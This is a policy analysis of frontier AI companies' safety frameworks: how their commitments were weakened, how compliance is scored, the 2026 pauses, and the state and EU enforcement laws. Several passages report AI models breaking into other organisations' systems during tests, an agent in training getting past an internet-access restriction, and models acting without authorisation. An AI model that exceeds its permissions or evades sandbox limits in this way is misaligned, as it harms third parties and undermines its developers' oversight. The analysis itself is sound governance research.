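A count of weakened commitments does not show how strong they were to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention and up to 100% for a detailed commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower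 than "we will".

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere, in last place, 8%. No company scored above 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. None committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

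Some of the gaps would be easy to close. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is largest in governance, where the best commitments together would score 75% but the median company scores 20%. Other industries have had boards, risk officers and auditors for decades, so AI companies would not have to invent them. In risk analysis, the best commitments together would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out good methods yet.

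Stelling and colleagues judged whether a commitment was present and how detailed it was, not whether it would work, so a company could score well with a clear threshold that was far too high. All the reviewers worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped to write G42's framework. Six of the 12 companies have since replaced the text that the reviewers scored, including Anthropic, which was scored on version 2.2.

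### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision weakens its framework in more places than any other revision Zhu traced. It is best known for dropping the commitment to pause, but Anthropic had already started to loosen that commitment.

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It called its tiers of protection AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 2.0 of its framework, from October 2024, Anthropic said that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog.

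Version 2.2 kept a narrower pause. If a model in training became as capable as one that required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until that security was in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced this with a promise to delay only if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Williams and Freund point out that "highly capable" is a very high bar. The model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter to international security.

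Anthropic also divided its old commitments into two groups. It will keep the protections it already has, including ASL-3, whatever its rivals do. More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also merged two thresholds for automated AI research into one, set at the higher level. It no longer promises to produce an "affirmative case" at the lower threshold explaining how it has reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level.

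In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every public model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significant additional risk. It assesses the overall risk and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Anthropic also began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to start ambitious research projects on unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic calls the goals "no hard commitments", though it says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

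Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the position of the only company that keeps its safeguard in the release race described earlier. Anthropic also cited the incentive to find that a model fell below a threshold, and said that detailed requirements for future models had been too rigid. Defenders of the change add that a company may lose confidence that its model is safe long before it can persuade a government that the model is dangerous, and that a lone pause in that period could look like a false alarm.

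Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but defend it by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used its escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

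Critics reply that an inconvenient promise can still be useful. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A Risk Report that describes the danger as unacceptable while justifying a release will probably get less attention. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund share several of the critics' concerns. They worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also think a company that blames a lack of collective action should push harder for regulation.

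The comparison of three options omits a fourth, in which Anthropic would have kept the pause but tied the exception to something outsiders can check, such as a rival's public release of a model with similar test scores. Anthropic could then have responded to real competition, but could not have escaped the promise merely by changing its mind about its lead. Such a rule would be hard to write because rivals also have unreleased models, but version 3.0 leaves the judgement about the lead entirely to Anthropic.

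### Four ways to loosen a commitment

Google DeepMind once had a threshold for models that led to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new wording omits the baseline years and the example of how much acceleration would count. Google also changed "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" to "has been used", so the threshold no longer covers a model that could be used this way but has not been.

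Google and xAI have made some of their commitments optional. In the previous version of its framework, Google wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming" (attacks by expert testers) and through revisions to its view of the threats. Under version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI had committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but since August 2025 its framework has said only that it "may notify" them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

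**Moving a duty to another document.** Until version 3.0, Anthropic's policy included plans for security audits, which it expected to include "independent validation of threat modeling and risk assessment results". The nearest equivalent is now in its legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which says its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic does not connect the two in its account of the revision. The new wording is less specific, but the move could make the duty easier to enforce if a law requires the company to follow the compliance document. The move also makes the history harder to check. Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance document, so Zhu had to use the July 2026 text for the comparison.

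**Adding a clause about rivals.** In April 2025 OpenAI added its clause on rivals that release a dangerous system "without comparable safeguards", and listed it as item 11 in its changelog. Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer would pass, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors already create.

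These clauses reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, but they can also let standards fall across the industry. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model adds 10% to the existing risk. Each developer can call its own contribution small, but the total risk rises by 61%. OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer, but OpenAI itself judges whether it does, and the least careful company determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards.

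A clause about rivals can also lead a developer to strengthen its protections. Anthropic now commits to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if it has strong evidence of them and can match them at a similar cost. A company that wanted to raise standards could therefore publish evidence of which protections work and what they cost.

### Revisions during 2026

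Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. Zhu traced the first of these revisions in full and found 56 commitments unchanged, four weakened and one added. In its compliance document, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in June and again in July. xAI's latest version in the corpus dates from 30 June and Naver's from 7 July.

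Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced under the same label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but two were material, both in Meta's framework. In March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models covered, so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

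OpenAI's framework is older than most of the others. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported a rewrite of the framework, but the new version had not appeared on OpenAI's news page by 9 November. On 18 November OpenAI published a description of how it contains models during research, tests and monitors them before wider internal use, and protects them after release. That description is more up to date than the framework, but it is a blog post and is not covered by OpenAI's procedure for amending the framework.

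### From text to conduct

A developer can weaken the text of its framework without becoming less safe. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was never likely to pause, deleting the promise to do so changed what outsiders could expect more than it changed what the company would do. The new text would then be a more accurate guide to its behaviour.

Some deleted thresholds had also offered little protection. Until June 2026, xAI's test for releasing a model included a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie. A model could have lied in 49% of cases and still met this requirement. xAI replaced it with a general statement that it would decide whether each risk was acceptable, which removed a number that outsiders could check.

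Counting changes also gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a vital one. By Zhu's count, OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed in April 2025, yet ailabwatch judged the new version better. Both can be right if a few improvements mattered more than many small losses.

Stelling and colleagues note that a company may disclose less than it does, because detailed promises expose it to legal liability, or may publish promises that it does not keep. Some smaller companies made stronger commitments than the leading developers on particular criteria, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because a company with less capable models is less likely to have to act on its promises.

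The timing of a change can help show whether a company was correcting a mistake or escaping a commitment. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework published in August no longer contained them. Removing a threshold after a model exceeds it looks worse than removing one that no model was close to reaching. It is not conclusive, though, because a company often discovers that a threshold is badly drawn only when a model reaches it. The best evidence would be internal records showing when and why staff first proposed the change, which an auditor could request.

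### A duty to list each change

Under Zhu's proposed enumeration duty, a developer that revises its framework would have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for Google's safety cases might read: "Updates to safety cases: 'will be updated' replaced by 'may be updated if deemed necessary'. Weaker."

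California and the EU already require developers to explain revisions, but even a long and sincere explanation can be incomplete. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 of its framework ran to more than 14,000 words but did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, it did not mention that Anthropic had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

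The evidence that lists work better than prose is weaker than the proposal suggests. The strict rate was 61% for revisions with an itemised account and 70% for those with a narrative one, but with only eight revisions the difference could be due to chance. Zhu also reports that the rate tends to be lower when a developer publishes more items, with a correlation of -0.58, but this weakens to -0.13 when items are counted per material change. Existing changelogs mostly describe groups of changes, so they don't show how well a list of every change would work.

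Zhu's one direct test used a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit, which Anthropic published with version 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes, but the accompanying changelog and version history did not fully identify two of them. Zhu argues that a redline would satisfy the proposed duty, but a redline does not separate material changes from editorial ones or state their direction. Six of the 15 passages marked in Anthropic's redline were editorial. If a developer rewrote its whole framework, almost every line of the redline could be marked, so the law should also require a list of the material changes.

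Companies would argue about which changes are material. Zhu's coders agreed strongly on that question, which suggests that a written definition can settle most cases, although the coders were only Zhu and Claude models. With such a definition, the duty would be close to a fixed, testable standard, because an inspector could compare the two texts and identify any change missing from the list without judging whether the new policy was safe. The inspector would need both texts, so the law should also require companies to keep old versions public and give every changed file a new version number. The law should cover compliance documents and roadmaps too, or companies could move commitments there to avoid the duty.

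Listing changes would take little work, since even the largest revision that Zhu traced had only 86 changes. A list would particularly help auditors by showing them what a company used to require of itself. An auditor who checks a company against its current framework treats every earlier weakening as the normal standard. But the duty to list changes would not prevent any weakening, since a company could comply fully by publishing an accurate list of 56 weaker commitments on time.

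## Whether developers kept their commitments

Comparing versions of a framework shows what a developer promised, but most of the evidence about whether it kept the promise is inside the company. Researchers have therefore had to rely largely on what companies publish about themselves.

### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of what companies promised with what they did. It scores all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments from July 2023 onwards. The paper breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewarded outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each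 of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first companies to sign scored higher than later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what those companies did anyway. If so, a high score is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

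Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from, averaging 92%. But half of the companies automatically got full marks because they did not make models that generate audio or images, while the other half averaged 84%. Without those automatic points, the overall average across all commitments would fall from 53% to about 50%.

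The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because it lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, at 0% in the text and 100% in a table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0%. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private safety information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

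A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Companies also have good reasons not to describe exactly how they guard their model weights. A company that did 80% of what it promised and published evidence for two-thirds of that would score 53%, the same as a company that did 53% and published evidence for all of it.

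The scores can also be too generous, because many of the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety group, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They were stricter with some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for finding security flaws, but got no point because it did not say that these covered its AI systems.

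### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

Only four companies had published a safety framework when *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) came out that September. By May 2025, 12 had, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that companies announced more than half of their frameworks in 2025, so at least seven must have appeared within about four months of the deadline. The deadline seems to have at least prompted companies to publish something.

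Ten of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul had a framework by May 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two of the 12 companies with frameworks, Magic and NVIDIA, were not Seoul signatories. The remaining six signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of these six is among the 12 developers whose frameworks Zhu collected in 2026.

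xAI arguably missed the deadline too. Gallagher describes its February 2025 document as a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late. That version contained xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. xAI's published rule did at least make the dispute possible, because outsiders could compare the model's score with the limit.

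### A missing evaluation

In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Gallagher reports that The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations of Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations of that model applied. When the group followed up, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed Deep Think was safe. Seven days after Deep Think came out, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from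 the start, so people had been using an unannounced model for those seven days.

The evidence for that is circumstantial. A change in how a model reasons or keeps its notes can also raise its score, so a higher score does not prove that the model was new. But the commitment covered any large rise in performance, whatever the cause. If Google's second answer is accurate, Google did the tests and kept its promise, but the only evidence outsiders have is the company's own statement.

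In a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

Outside checks could settle some of these disputes, but few exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "remain limited", partly because most frameworks are new and little information is public. There are also no standardised external audits.

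### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index to put reputational pressure on companies. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a voluntary survey of the companies.

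| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
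| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C+ in the previous edition and xAI's from a D, while Meta's had risen from a D. The institute also says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

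The overall grade reflects more than whether a company kept its promises. It combines safety frameworks with research, governance and current harms, and the reviewers also considered matters such as military work. Anthropic could therefore come first even though the reviewers criticised its military work and its retreat from its promise to pause. Companies also get credit for disclosure, since information sharing is one of the six areas and a good survey answer can provide evidence for the others.

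eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Within three months of the July grades, each of the top three companies had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Google's model had hacked three companies in May, before the index came out. But according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The reviewers could not have taken it into account unless Google had told them.

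Counting disclosed incidents would not solve the problem, because a company that never looked for incidents would have none to disclose and might appear safer. Anthropic announced its own three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also showed restraint in 2026 when it was to their disadvantage. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, so the Preparedness Framework may have influenced the decision before it strictly required anything. But OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach, and nobody outside the company can tell whether either reason alone would have been enough.

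OpenAI's September pause was more clearly a response to an incident. OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Neither explanation involves a model crossing a capability threshold.

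Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The framework may have played a part in the decision, since it requires safeguards against misaligned models before deployment, but OpenAI gave the model's behaviour as the reason. Shelving a model that is nearly ready to sell gives up revenue more directly than pausing a training run.

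Anthropic also took its first step after an incident. On 31 August, a month after announcing that Claude had hacked three organisations, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The timing suggests that Anthropic was responding to those breaches, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not specifically require such a pause.

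### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and described steps the company was already taking. The main one, quoted in StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

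Amodei says Anthropic delayed because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay, and he does not cite a requirement in the Responsible Scaling Policy as a reason. The policy's promise to delay depends on Anthropic having a significant lead, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay therefore seems to go beyond what Anthropic had promised.

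At the same time, Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of another while testing continued. Amodei called these "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

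Publicity is another possible motive. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and a reputation for caution might appeal to customers and regulators. But it had already disclosed the delay to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scornful blog post about the announcement, accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

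The prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay happened, but it also suggests a commercial reason for the delay. It describes the delay as protection against the theft of model weights, which are among the company's most valuable property. Better security would make criminals or a hostile government less likely to obtain a stolen model, and would also protect the company's investment.

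How much Anthropic gave up is unclear. If it had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. But OpenAI had shelved its own new model two months earlier, so Anthropic was at less risk of falling behind than if all its competitors had been speeding up. It also continued to release products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic may have lost more ground in an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

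In the simple release race described earlier, a company that cares only about profit never keeps a costly safeguard that its competitors don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic's six-week delay is a modest exception, unless protecting its weights justified the delay commercially. The delay fits the version of the release-race model in which a company will give up a limited amount for its reputation or its managers' principles, but it does not show what Anthropic would do if the right step required a year's delay.

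Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its safeguards are good enough. Amodei says he will extend the delay if they are not ready by January, but the company could instead lower its standard without outsiders knowing.

An evaluator working inside Anthropic could check the training schedule and whether the company follows its new rule to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. The wait is easy to verify, but safety research is exempt, and someone must decide which research qualifies. Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI made the same promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits both companies with letting evaluators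 in but says the access has fallen short of the promise, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

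## How laws enforce the frameworks, and what has been enforced

An evaluator working inside a company can report that the company broke its own rule, but only a public authority can punish the company for it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law that gives an authority this power. Only the Californian and European laws were in force in 2026, and by early December no authority had announced a penalty against a frontier developer under either.

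### How a company's document becomes binding

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company fails to comply with its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty.

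Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every model above a certain biology threshold before release. The company decides that a model is above the threshold but releases it without those tests. The attorney general would have to prove those facts, but not that the release was dangerous. If the framework had said only that the company "may" use outside experts, skipping the tests would not have been a breach. SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to outside testing, and a weak approach satisfies the law if the company describes and follows it.

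The company can also rewrite the framework. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law sets no standard for the justification, and no official can reject an inadequate one. Because of the 30-day window, a company could drop a commitment on the first of the month, release a model on the second that would have broken it, and tell the public at the end of the month. The attorney general might argue that a company must follow its published framework until it publishes a new one, but the law's wording does not settle this.

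SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This ban could apply to a company that ignored a commitment while telling the public it was complying. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

In the EU, a company's duties come from the law rather than from its own framework. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties, which includes writing a framework. Companies may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission can therefore object that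 a framework does too little to reduce the risks. California can object that a framework omits a required subject or that the company did not follow it, but not that its promises are weak.

### The four laws compared

New York's law is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the state legislature amended to resemble SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 became the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* when the governor signed it in July 2026. *Article 101* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets the fines. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the Code's two shortest deadlines for reporting incidents.

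| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models; extra safety duties for systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
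| **What to publish or follow** | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, with risk summaries that computers can read | Assess and reduce systemic risk; companies that sign the Code give the regulator a framework and a report on each model |
| **Explaining revisions** | New text and a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | A changelog saying how and why the framework changed |
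| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; longer for some other harms |
| **Outside checks** | None required | None required | Independent compliance audit every year | Outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
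| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office makes rules and receives reports | Attorney general; the emergency management agency receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

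The state laws impose some duties without a penalty. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns $400 million a year must publish a report on the model and notify the state of critical incidents, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers a critical incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer gains less under New York's law by investigating slowly.

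New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement mostly covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. New York's office can also make further rules, and the law specifically lets it consider requiring more reporting, so the state could tighten some of the duties without passing another law.

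### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a developer to hire an auditor to check its compliance. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. It must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls.

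The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the Act permits the same redactions in what they see. An official might therefore learn that a deviation occurred without seeing the evidence for it.

The audit covers compliance with the law, which includes following the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audit would still raise the chance that a breach leads to a penalty, because an outsider would routinely look for breaches.

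Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the Act requires. The first audits are not due until 2028.

California relies more on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. With these protections, employees could reveal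 breaches that no outsider would notice, but the law does not protect engineers who have no responsibility for risk.

### Broken promises as deception

A developer that breaks a public promise could also face a case under consumer-protection law, even in a state with no AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

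Privacy policies are the closest precedent. For years the FTC has treated breaking a published privacy policy as deceiving customers, even if no law required the policy. Facebook settled charges of this kind in 2011 and accepted an order governing its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Suppose a developer tells business customers that it tests every model for dangerous cyber abilities before release, then skips the tests for one model. A bank that chose the model partly for its security would have good reason to feel deceived. The FTC would have a harder case if the promise concerned a danger that customers rarely consider, such as help with biological weapons, because it would have to show that the promise mattered to their choice. The case would be harder still if the framework said only that the developer "may" run the tests.

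The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates it, so the first case costs the company much less than the second. But an order is harder for the company to change than a framework under SB 53, which the company can amend itself. Changing an order requires the agency's or a court's agreement, and FTC orders commonly last 20 years.

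State consumer laws can impose penalties for a first offence. California's allows up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. If a false safety promise misled 100,000 customers, the theoretical maximum would be $250 million, far above SB 53's $1 million. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so the attorney general could sue under both. But a court might decide that a technical framework was not a statement to consumers. A company could also avoid future claims by openly withdrawing the promise before acting against it.

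### What the maximum penalties can deter

Under the deterrence condition described earlier, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must at least equal what the company gains from the breach. For a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover, a penalty of 3% of turnover is $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' turnover, while a $1 million penalty is about 13 minutes' turnover.

The table shows the largest gain that each maximum penalty could deter.

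| Chance of a penalty | $1 million cap | $3 million cap | 3% of turnover ($1.2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $1.2 billion |
| 20% | $200,000 | $600,000 | $240 million |
| 5% | $50,000 | $150,000 | $60 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $12 million |

In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping a safeguard. The maximum European penalty would deter that developer if the chance of being penalized was at least 4.2%. A single penalty at California's $1 million cap would be too small to deter it, even if the state caught every breach. Legislators had cut the cap from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but a single $10 million penalty would also have been too small.

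California could seek more than $1 million by proving several violations, but it would need at least 50 to match a $50 million gain, even if punishment were certain. New York and Illinois would each need 18, because every violation after the first can cost $3 million. None of the three laws specifies how to count violations, which matters more than the difference between the caps. A company that releases a model without a promised test and leaves it on sale for 60 days might have committed one violation or 60.

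The calculation uses maximum fines, which regulators rarely impose. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The company has a right to respond before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, $120 million, the chance of a penalty would have to be almost 42% to deter the same breach.

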